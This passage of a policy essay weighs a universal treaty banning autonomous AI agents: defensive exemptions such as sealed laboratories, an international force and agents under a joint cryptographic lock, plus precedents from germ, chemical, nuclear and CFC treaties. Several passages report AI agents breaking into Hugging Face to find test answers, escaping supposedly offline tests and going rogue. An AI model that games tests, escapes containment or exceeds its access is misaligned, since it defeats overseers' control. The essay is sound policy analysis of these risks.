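A laboratory could repeat all three projects with software. It could run an open model that criminals already have to see whether a hospital's alarms detect it, much as Jefferson would have tested a vaccine. It could ask a small team to assemble a capable agent from 16 chips and public models to see whether inspectors notice. Or it could write a program that spreads from computer to computer and give it a harmless task, which would raise the same objection as Clear Vision.

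Harmless substitutes are less useful with agents than with germs. The bacteria in the Nevada factory couldn't have given anyone anthrax even if they had leaked, but an agent with a harmless goal can still break into other people's computers while pursuing it. For example, OpenAI agents entered Hugging Face in July 2026 while looking for the answers to a test.

The difference in quantity is even bigger. A gram of nerve gas may be enough to test a mask, but an army equipped for chemical war would need about a billion times as much, if the French estimate of 1,000 tons is right. Making that would take a factory and a lot of time. By contrast, a connection of 10 gigabits per second can copy a model with 120 billion weights (240 gigabytes at two bytes per weight) in a little over three minutes. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has enough memory for more than 3,000 copies. A government with one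 legal agent and a large chatbot service could therefore have thousands of agents within hours.

A limit on the number of copies would do little to prevent this. The treaty would have to limit which chips may run agents and keep the model's weights inside the laboratory. It should also limit how capable the agents are. If a laboratory keeps only models that anyone can download, a thief gains almost nothing by stealing one. The danger comes from whatever the laboratory has that outsiders lack, such as a stronger model, special training in hacking or a list of unrepaired flaws.

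It therefore matters whether a laboratory copies a known threat or invents a new one. Enemark describes how scientists at Saint Louis University repeated an Australian experiment that made mousepox deadlier, and developed drugs that worked against the modified virus in mice. They later used the same technique on cowpox, which can infect people. Critics asked why anyone should create a danger that might never have existed. Gerald Parker, an American biodefence official, promised in an interview that his programme would enhance germs only if validated information indicated that someone else may already have done so. A similar rule for agents would allow laboratories to recreate one that had escaped but not to build a better one out of curiosity, so defenders would always start work after the threat had appeared.

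Defenders may also need agents to chase a rogue agent through a network, if services and people are too slow. The weapons treaties don't have this problem, because sarin is no defence against sarin and an army needs it only for tests. A few sealed copies of an agent are enough for testing, but a force that can fight has to be large and capable, which gives other countries reason to fear it.

### A sealed laboratory for every party

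The closest equivalent to the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule would let each party run agents in one declared laboratory, on perhaps 16 chips, with no connection to outside networks. The government would hold the agents, and inspectors would watch the site permanently.

These laboratories would do most of their work before an attack, testing alarms and finding flaws for others to repair. During an attack they could study a captured copy and send out advice, probably within hours or days. They couldn't intervene directly, because their agents would never leave the building.

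The seal would have to be physical, because in 2026 agents got online from tests that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. An agent on a computer with no network cable or wireless equipment would probably need human help to escape. But an employee could carry the weights out on a drive, much as Tucker's scientist could carry out a vial.

The number of laboratories matters a great deal. If each had a 1% chance per year (an invented figure) of losing an agent through theft or escape, independently of the others, then every added laboratory would raise the chance of at least one loss.

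| Laboratories | Chance of at least one loss in a year |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% |
| 4 | 4% |
| 24, as many states as have Schedule 1 facilities | 21% |
| 193, one for every party to the CWC | 86% |

If countries shared laboratories, it would be harder for a state to train attackers under the name of defence. The Soviet Union hid its work on germ weapons for years behind Biopreparat, which looked like a maker of vaccines. Tucker recommended joint biodefence studies because foreign colleagues can reassure their governments about what goes on inside. But even a laboratory that does only defensive work gives its government trained staff and working agents, so a government that decided to leave the treaty would have a head start.

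### An international force

The fastest arrangement would be for an international body to keep agents running and send them against a rogue agent anywhere. If a hospital had already given the body access to its network, the agents could start work within minutes of an alarm. If the hospital's government first had to approve a request, as under Article X, the response might take hours or days. Many governments would hesitate to give foreign agents standing access to hospital and ministry networks, because the agents could also use it to search for secrets.

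The best-known plan of this kind is in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Bengio, 2023), which proposed that several democracies fund a network of independent nonprofit laboratories to build defensive AI against rogue AI. Bengio argued that people would need help from smarter-than-human AI to counter an enemy that was also smarter than humans. He called for regulation, safety research and research on countermeasures together, because he expected some people to ignore or evade even good rules.

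The laboratories would share their results but keep their defensive methods secret from everyone else, so that a rogue AI couldn't learn how to get around them. Their rules would forbid using the technology for military or economic dominance. A multilateral organisation would set standards and might pool some of the money and computing power. Bengio wanted it linked to a global institution such as the United Nations, so that a few rich countries wouldn't end up with all the power.

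Bengio preferred several laboratories because any single one could fail. A coup might put it in the wrong hands, or its own AI might go rogue. The others could then respond with systems of similar ability. But if each laboratory has a 2% chance per year of losing control of an AI, the chance that at least one of five does so is almost 10%. Bengio's network would have more escapes but a better chance of stopping each one. By the break-even rule for abolition, it is worth having only if the extra protection outweighs the extra incidents.

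His secrecy creates the same problem as the American projects did. Clarke also argued that enemies should learn as little as possible about the defences, and other countries had to guess what the work was for. Inspectors who could see everything would reduce the suspicion, but each of them could also leak the methods.

Membership is a harder problem. Bengio limited the network to democracies because he thought authoritarian governments were more likely to make unsafe decisions and to use AI to keep themselves in power. He would share some safety methods with all countries, but China would have no laboratory in the network. Under a universal ban, China would have to give up its own agents and trust a group of rival states with the best ones. Admitting China would remove this objection, but it would also remove one of Bengio's safeguards, the restriction to democracies.

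He wasn't designing an exception to a ban, though, and a ban would change parts of the plan. The laboratories were supposed to stay ahead of rogue AIs built with the latest published research. A freeze would slow that research, so the laboratories might manage with existing models.

It is also less clear now that the laboratories would need agents. Bengio pointed out in 2023 that an AI that can't act autonomously is safer but harder to sell, which was one of his reasons for keeping companies out. In 2025 he and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI, which would judge whether actions are dangerous without taking any itself. Laboratories that built only such systems could operate under a universal ban without an exemption. But they would have trouble with an intruder that adapts faster than people can approve each response.

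In his December 2025 essay *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, Bengio named three catastrophic risks: chaos caused by weak actors, too much power in the hands of strong ones, and loss of control to rogue AI. A permanent force of defensive agents might reduce the danger from weak actors and rogue AI, but it would give a lot of power to whoever commanded it.

### Agents under joint lock

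Governments could instead keep defensive agents switched off and encrypted until several governments agree to release them. In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide up the key. The key is treated as a number, and a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph at that number. Each government gets a different point on the line. Many lines pass through any single point, so one point doesn't reveal the key, but any two points determine the line and therefore the key. A parabola takes three points to determine, so using one instead of a line would require three governments to agree.

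The number of governments that must agree affects both speed and security. The table assumes that governments act independently, and that each has an 80% chance of agreeing within an hour and a 5% chance per year of having its part of the key stolen. Both percentages are invented.

| Governments needed | Chance of release within an hour | Yearly chance that a thief can unlock the agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
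| 1 of 1 | 80% | 5% |
| 2 of 2 | 64% | 0.25% |
| 3 of 5 | 94% | 0.12% |
| 5 of 5 | 33% | 0.00003% |

Requiring three governments out of five to agree is better on both counts than requiring two out of two. If the two-member council that Scher and colleagues propose for their treaty also controlled the key, either the United States or China could block a release, perhaps to hide that the rogue agent came from its own secret programme. With five holders, the others could still approve the release. But governments don't decide independently, and three close allies among the five might act as a single holder.

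An agent can take over an undefended company network in little more than five hours, so even an hour's delay in deploying stored agents is long. They would be more useful against an agent that had been spreading for days. Stored agents also go out of date as software changes, so their keepers would have to unlock them for regular tests, and the agents could be stolen or escape during each test.

The lock protects only the copy inside it, and whoever built the agents could have kept another, so inspectors would have to be present from training to encryption. After a release, the agents should run in a guarded data centre and reach infected computers through the network. If they copied themselves onto those computers, as RAND's hunter programs would, nobody could be sure of recovering every copy, and anyone who captured one could use it.

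| | Sealed laboratories | International force | Agents under joint lock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who holds the agents | Each government | An international body or a network of laboratories | Several governments, each with part of the key |
| How fast they can act | Advice in hours or days | Minutes with standing access | Hours or days |
| How someone could steal them | An employee copies the weights | A spy joins the staff | The builder keeps a copy, or a thief gets enough parts of the key |
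| How a holder could misuse them | Trains attackers under the name of defence | Spies on countries it protects | Agrees with other holders to attack somebody |
| When they could escape | During research, if the seal fails | At any time | During tests and after release |

Sealed laboratories and locked agents would work best together. Laboratories could test defences every day using models that outsiders already have, while stronger agents stayed locked for emergencies. Of the three options, only the international force might stop a five-hour attack in time, but it requires governments to trust agents that never switch off.

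### When an exemption creates two tiers

A ban with an exemption is still universal if every party has the same right to the exemption and no party can keep enough to threaten the others. The one-tonne allowance in the Chemical Weapons Convention meets both conditions. The 2% reserve that George H. W. Bush proposed would have met neither, because only states that already had chemical weapons could have kept any, and the two largest holders would have kept hundreds of tons each.

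Allowing agents in sealed laboratories gives everyone the same right, but even a few agents may still be a threat, since a single one can take over an undefended network. A few copies that cannot lawfully leave a laboratory are much less threatening than a few that their owner is allowed to send out, but only if the seal holds. Limiting the agents' abilities would help keep the ban universal.

Whether an international force treats countries equally depends on who commands it. If only the United States and China do, Brazil and Kenya are in the lower tier, even if the agents officially belong to the whole world. The same is true of a key that only those two countries hold. Adding elected members could make either arrangement more equal, provided the agents could also act in Washington or Beijing when a rogue agent came from there.

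An equal right to run a laboratory may also be worth little to a country that can't afford one. Only about one CWC party in eight has a Schedule 1 facility, and the others depend on help under Article X. A treaty on agents could give every party a right to the repairs and alarms that the laboratories develop, and to emergency help during an attack. In comments to a US advisory committee, Bengio suggested attracting countries in the Global South to an AI treaty by giving them a share of the benefits. The NPT offers a similar bargain with nuclear power, but its members still resent the division between states that may have nuclear weapons and states that may not. The bargain may work better for agents, because a repair to hospital software protects Kenya and the United States equally well.

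Exemptions can also grow. Tucker notes that American civilian biodefence cost $414 million a year at the time of the 2001 attacks, and that the government asked for $7.6 billion for 2005. The BWC had no numerical limit that could have slowed this growth. After a serious attack by a rogue agent, governments would immediately want larger laboratories and stronger agents, and the countries with the most chips could build them first. The treaty should therefore set the number of sites and chips in advance and require a vote of all the parties to raise either.

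## Whether the leading AI powers would accept the ban

All these designs assume that the countries with the best agents would join. The United States and China would have to give up a technology that each expects to make it richer and stronger than the other. Great powers have given up weapons before, though, and the United States once did so without waiting for a treaty.

### Why Nixon gave up germs

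On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced biological warfare for the United States. He had ordered the first review of the subject in more than 15 years at the urging of his defence secretary, Melvin Laird. Summaries in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* show that Laird also objected to the phrase "chemical and biological warfare" because it combined two separate programmes. Nixon dropped the phrase and made a different decision about each programme.

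The secret order to officials, reproduced in the State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), kept the chemical arsenal for deterrence and retaliation. The United States would not use gas first, but this promise didn't cover tear gas or herbicides, which its forces were using in Vietnam. It gave up germ weapons altogether, including those that only make people ill. Defensive research could continue, including research into offensive uses where scientists needed it to work out what to defend against. The CIA was to keep watching other countries' programmes.

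Germ weapons were of little use to the American armed forces because they take days to work and the wind can carry them to the wrong people. In his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), Nixon warned of "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences", including global epidemics. But American trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that a few aircraft could infect people across a very large area.

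Matthew Meselson, who knew Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger from Harvard, argued to him that germ weapons could give poor countries a cheap way to kill as many people as a nuclear bomb would. The United States already had the bomb, so it had little to gain from germ weapons and a lot to lose if they spread, and its own programme was showing other countries that they worked.

Moral stigma probably mattered less. The public was angry about tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and about the thousands of sheep that died in Utah in 1968 after an army nerve gas test. But almost none of this anger was about biological weapons, and Nixon kept chemical weapons.

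The US nuclear arsenal made it easy for Nixon to give up biological weapons. William Safire, one of his speechwriters, later recalled him saying that the United States would never use germs and would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. Nixon assured the public that giving up biological weapons would not leave the country open to surprise by an enemy who cheated. The Soviet Union then cheated on an enormous scale, but the United States came to no known harm from it. Nixon was wrong to expect much restraint from Moscow, but the United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

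### What would stand in reserve for agents

Nuclear weapons could also deter one kind of attack by AI agents. Even without agents of its own, the United States could threaten to retaliate with missiles or bombers if China used agents to shut down the American power grid, provided it knew China was responsible.

The threat would not deter a rogue agent, which has no cities to lose. Nor would it stop a rival from secretly using agents to design better drugs, chips and aircraft. A secret group of agents is useful every day, unlike a secret stock of anthrax, which gives its owner no advantage until a war begins. No president would threaten nuclear war over a 5% rise in the productivity of Chinese factories, but twenty years of such gains could greatly change the balance of power.

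A freeze would leave governments better prepared to respond to violations than abolition would. Each side would keep its existing agents, so a government that discovered a violation could respond with them at once. Under abolition, it would have only its stored models to fall back on.

The table compares the conditions under which great powers have accepted or refused a ban. The judgements about agents are rough.

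| | Germ weapons, 1969 | Chemical weapons, 1991 | Nuclear weapons today | AI agents today |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Military value to a great power | Low | Low | High | High and rising |
| Stigma | Strong | Strong | Strong, but mostly among states without them | Weak |
| Danger if others get them | High | Moderate | High | High |
| Other means of deterrence | Nuclear weapons | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Nothing comparable | Enough against an attack by a state, useless against a rogue agent |
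| Peacetime value | None | None | Prestige | Very large |
| Accepted a ban? | Yes | Yes | No | |

AI agents resemble germ weapons in one respect, the danger if others get them. That danger could lead the great powers either to give up agents themselves or to keep them while trying to deny them to others. In 1969 it was an argument for giving up germ weapons, because the United States could hardly persuade other countries to renounce them while it kept its own. But the same fear had produced the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty a year earlier, which let the great powers keep their nuclear weapons. They tend to prefer this second solution when a weapon is useful to them.

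### A ban without the states that have the bomb

In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in January 2021. It bans having nuclear weapons as well as using them, with no exception for the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states. A nuclear-armed state may join and then destroy its arsenal under supervision.

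None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) counts 101 countries that have joined or are joining, but the absentees also include the NATO members, Japan, South Korea and Australia, which rely on American nuclear weapons for protection. Perera (2026), in *TPNW First Review Conference 2026*, divides the 101 into 75 full parties and 26 that have signed but not ratified. Germany attended the parties' first meeting as an observer. According to the Arms Control Association's *States-Parties Meet on Nuclear Arms Ban Treaty*, its delegate said that joining would conflict with Germany's membership of NATO, including nuclear deterrence, at a time when Russia was openly aggressive.

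The treaty's first review conference ended in New York on 4 December 2026. The parties adopted a declaration that calls nuclear deterrence a "fallacy" and urges every other state to join, as Jiji Press reported in *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). They also took nine decisions by consensus. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) describes one that sets up a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but the parties put off creating a trust fund to pay for it. Another, Perera notes, makes the treaty's scientific advisory group permanent. The NPT's conference in May couldn't agree on a final document. Consensus is easier among the ban treaty's parties because none of them has nuclear weapons to give up.

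The nine nuclear-armed states, all outside the treaty, spent a record $118.8 billion on nuclear weapons in 2025, 19% more than the year before, according to ICAN's *2025 Nuclear Weapons Spending Reaches $119 billion*. ICAN is the main campaign for the treaty, so it has no reason to flatter these governments or to make the treaty look ineffective. The treaty's supporters never expected quick results. They hope stigma will build over decades, as it did for poison gas, and five years is too short to judge that.

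A ban on agents could easily end up in the same position. Austria, Kenya and Brazil could sign a treaty next year with the same terms for every country, but the agents in California and Hangzhou would keep running.

Smaller countries have one kind of leverage over AI that they lack over nuclear weapons. The United States needs nothing from Austria to build a warhead, but it needs Dutch lithography machines, Taiwanese factories and Korean memory to build AI chips. If those suppliers joined a ban and refused to sell to countries outside it, the great powers would have a strong reason to negotiate. But the suppliers also need American protection. In 2017 the Netherlands, the only NATO member that took part in the negotiations, cast the single vote against the treaty banning nuclear weapons.

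### Why arms control is rare

Political science research on arms control helps explain which bans great powers accept. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman note that two rivals who both arm at great expense often end up about where they began, so both would gain by agreeing to arm less. Yet such agreements are very uncommon, and Coe and Vaynman argue that inspection is the main obstacle. A treaty must let each side see enough to know that the other is complying, but whatever inspectors see can also help an enemy plan an attack.

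They test this on the arms race between the great powers before the Second World War, on the Cold War and on Iraq after 1991. Iraq's complaint that inspectors were spying for its enemies was partly true. American officials acknowledged in 1999 that their intelligence services had used the UN inspections to eavesdrop on Iraq. The United States and Britain had bombed Iraqi military sites in December 1998.

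The argument can be written as a simple condition, though this is a simplification of Coe and Vaynman's model. Let m be how much the inspectors see. They need to see at least m₁ to catch cheating reliably, and the host won't let them see more than m₂. A treaty is possible only if

m₁ ≤ m₂.

The early American–Soviet treaties on nuclear missiles met this condition by limiting things that satellites could count, such as silos and submarines. Each side could therefore check the other's compliance without on-site inspections.

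*Dual Use Deception* (2023), by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, helps explain why m₁ and m₂ vary between technologies. They ask how easily an observer can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply it is built into a country's economy and armed forces. If the uses look alike, inspectors must look more closely, which raises m₁. If the technology is deeply built in, close inspection exposes much else, which lowers m₂. Agreement is hardest when the uses look alike and the technology is deeply built in.

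Autonomous agents are close to the worst case. Inspectors have to read the text to tell an agent from a chatbot, so m₁ is high. Hospitals, banks and armed forces may all use the same data centres, so m₂ is low.

Large training runs are easier to inspect, because inspectors can find a big data centre from outside and check its cables without learning what anybody typed. So both theories favour a freeze over abolition, although even a freeze would require the United States and China to show each other where most of their chips are.

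The chemical treaty fits poorly with Vaynman and Volpe's theory. Insecticide plants look much like nerve-gas plants, and every industrial country has a chemical industry, yet 193 states accepted inspections. Chemical companies helped design the inspections to protect their secrets. More importantly, the great powers no longer wanted the weapon, so they could accept inspections that would miss a small violation. The theory is therefore a guide to how hard agreement is. A weak desire for the weapon can make up for much of that difficulty, but few people would call the desire for AI agents weak.

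In confidential analysis, a machine reads the text and reports only violations. The host would expose much less, which would narrow the gap between m₁ and m₂. But each government would have to trust that the other hadn't tampered with the machine.

### What the agents are worth

There is no good estimate of what the world would lose by abolishing autonomous agents, because companies rarely separate them from other AI in their accounts, but some figures indicate the scale. In February 2026 Anthropic reported annualized revenue of $14 billion, including more than $2.5 billion from Claude Code, its programming agent. Both were growing several-fold a year. Epoch AI estimated in November that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026.

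OpenAI reported the same month that its median researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. Over 250 working days, that would be $600,000, more than most researchers earn. OpenAI pays less than list price for its own product, and its staff are not typical, but companies don't usually spend that much on a tool they could easily do without.

Investment is larger than revenue. Early in 2026 Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a total of about $650 billion that year, mostly on data centres. That is more than five times what the world spent on nuclear weapons in 2025, by ICAN's count. A ban wouldn't make the investment worthless, because the companies could still use the data centres to run AI services. But it would disappoint investors who had expected agents to do the work of whole departments.

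The loss to users depends on how well services and supervised agents could replace autonomous ones. A programmer might leave twenty autonomous agents running overnight but can perhaps supervise only two at once if she has to approve every step, so a ban would remove most of the benefit for her. A doctor who asks an AI about a scan and reads the answer would lose nothing.

Whether a government would accept such a loss depends on how dangerous it thinks agents are. Let B be the yearly benefit the country gives up, as a share of its national income, and let U be the harm of an irreversible catastrophe, in years of income. If the ban lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe by d, it is worth having when

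d × U > B.

Assume, purely for illustration, that a government values avoiding catastrophe at 30 years of national income.

| Yearly benefit given up | Reduction in yearly risk that justifies it |
| --- | --- |
| 0.3% of income | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 300 |

Many experts believe the risks are much larger than these. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and the median answer was a 5% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. Spread evenly over 20 years, that is about 1 in 400 a year. A ban that removed the whole risk would easily be worth 1% of national income, but not quite 10%.

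A government that shared the median researcher's estimate of the risk could rationally accept a large commercial loss. This assumes that the rival also complies and that the ban doesn't make rogue agents more dangerous by weakening defences. A government that thinks the risk is one in a million would reject even a tiny loss. Commercial value is therefore close to an absolute obstacle to the ban unless leaders are frightened, in which case it is less of an obstacle than it looks.

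Finke makes a similar point about inspections. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would end in nuclear war at one in three or higher. Finke argues that governments accepted international inspections because they believed in such risks, and would otherwise have considered the inspections too expensive or too great an intrusion on their sovereignty.

Finke cites an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. China would dislike a freeze, which could preserve that lead while in force, and the United States would dislike abolition, which would cancel the lead, at least on paper. Both would find either rule easier to accept if the gap closed, though each government would rather sign while it was ahead.

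### A useful product that the great powers banned

Great powers banned chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, even though they were useful in peacetime. Manufacturers used these gases in refrigerators, air conditioners, foam and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the gases would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

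The Montreal Protocol of 1987 first required richer countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. As the scientific findings grew more alarming and substitutes improved, the parties moved the deadline for a complete phase-out up to 1996. Every member of the United Nations has since joined.

Substitutes made this possible, but they weren't all ready when the negotiations began. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had largely stopped looking for them around 1980 because nobody would pay more for a replacement while CFCs were legal. It resumed the research when regulation looked likely, and in 1986, after years of resisting regulation, it supported international limits. It now stood to sell the replacements, and it could afford the change because CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue.

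AI companies would have a harder time. An agent developer could sell services instead, and might even support a ban that applied equally to its competitors, but many of these companies have staked their futures on selling AI that works without supervision. The most hopeful answer is Drexler's argument that services can provide nearly everything people want from agents. If he is right, services could replace agents and a ban would sacrifice little. But if a programmer really needs twenty agents working overnight, there is no substitute yet, and it might take a ban to make anyone look for one.

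The negotiators also used trade to press countries to join. Parties to the Montreal Protocol had to stop buying CFCs from countries outside it, and later to stop selling to them. They also restricted imports of products that contained CFCs. A country that stayed out would therefore lose suppliers and customers, and would lose more of them as more countries joined. South Korea, a growing exporter of refrigerators and cars, joined in 1992. Poorer countries got ten extra years for most deadlines and, from 1990, a fund that paid the additional cost of switching away from CFCs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

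Chips could play a similar role in a treaty on agents, as they are meant to in the MIRI draft. Access to AI services and a share of their profits could take the place of the fund. These terms might well persuade Brazil or India. They would do less to persuade the United States and China, the two countries that most need persuading, because the United States controls much of the chip supply that the others would lose and China is building its own.

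The United States expected to gain from the Montreal Protocol, so it didn't need the threat of trade penalties to join. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein reproduces an American government estimate that the treaty would cost the country $21 billion and bring about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly from fewer cancers. The estimated benefits were about $1.4 trillion even if no other country took part. No government has published a comparable estimate for a ban on autonomous AI agents, and it's hard to see how one could, since the main benefit would be avoiding an event that has never happened.

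CFCs are also easier to monitor than AI agents, which leave no trace in the air. In 2018 scientists measuring the air noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China. Nobody had to enter a factory to discover the violation, and the emissions fell again soon afterwards.

### What governments have agreed so far

The best-known public call for a ban came in October 2025 from the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on AI risk. In a one-sentence statement, the institute asked for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve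 Bannon.

Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called the statement too vague to turn into policy. He also pointed out that someone would have to build a superintelligence to prove it safe, and he feared that governments would give the job to a single project under their own control. A universal ban would then lead to a two-tier regime. The MIRI draft sets specific limits, which addresses his first complaint. It only partly addresses the second, because the council that enforces the limits could also relax them for a joint laboratory.

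The statement also would not restrict today's agents. Senator Bernie Sanders came closer to proposing that in September 2026, when he urged Trump to negotiate a "comprehensive" AI treaty with China. Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty* (2026) quotes a comparison with Reagan and Gorbachev's nuclear agreement and describes the aim as preventing AI "from acting independently of human control". Taken literally, that would mean abolishing autonomous agents. The 1987 nuclear treaty is an encouraging precedent in one respect, because it made both superpowers destroy a whole class of missiles under inspection. But it bound no other nuclear power, and it ended in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of cheating.

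Later that month Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to something much smaller, a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, along with a channel for communicating about serious incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments hadn't made clear what would count as an incident or what they would tell each other. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the dialogue is not specifically about the systems that the October statement would prohibit.

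The incident channel could still be valuable, since players in all four of RAND's exercises wanted a similar one. A hotline doesn't require either side to switch anything off, which is probably why they could agree on it.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", and according to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as the columnist Catherine Thorbecke reported in December. Voice of America reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this. Xi and President Biden had agreed more narrowly in 2024 that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

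Chinese officials talk about losing control of AI more openly than they used to. In November 2026 an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The country's planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. China has also long called for a larger UN role in governing AI, and in 2025 it proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation.

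But China's economic policy suggests that it is not preparing to abolish AI agents. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a target for new kinds of AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. "Under human control" could mean that a person approves each step, or just that somebody can switch the agent off, and Chinese officials seem to mean the second.

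The American government has been more hostile to binding rules. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Berkowitz notes that Trump has said the main thing in the AI race is beating China. Trump's talks with Xi suggest that he is willing to make deals directly with Beijing, which might favour a small council like the one in the MIRI draft over a treaty negotiated at the UN.

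Governments have made the most progress on autonomous weapons, but even there they have only started. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, a UN conference in Geneva agreed to begin drawing up rules for these weapons, with two years to produce a text. The Science Diplomat reported that governments had not decided whether the rules would be legally binding. The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The talks concern machines that select and attack targets, so they would not cover an agent that breaks into a bank.

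| Initiative | Status in early December 2026 | Would it bind the signatories' own agents? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superintelligence statement | A public petition | No. It binds nobody and concerns future systems |
| Sanders's treaty | One senator's proposal | Possibly, depending on the terms |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Agreed | No |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Described by Bessent, not in writing | Only military ones, and only as a promise |
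| Rules on autonomous weapons | Governments have two years to draft a text | Only weapons, if the rules become binding |

None of these would make the United States or China stop running any office agents. Requiring human involvement in military decisions comes closest, because it would restrict what both countries do with systems they already have. It would also be a good first test of the two theories. Neither army could easily show the other that a person had really made a decision, and neither would want foreign inspectors in its command centres to check.
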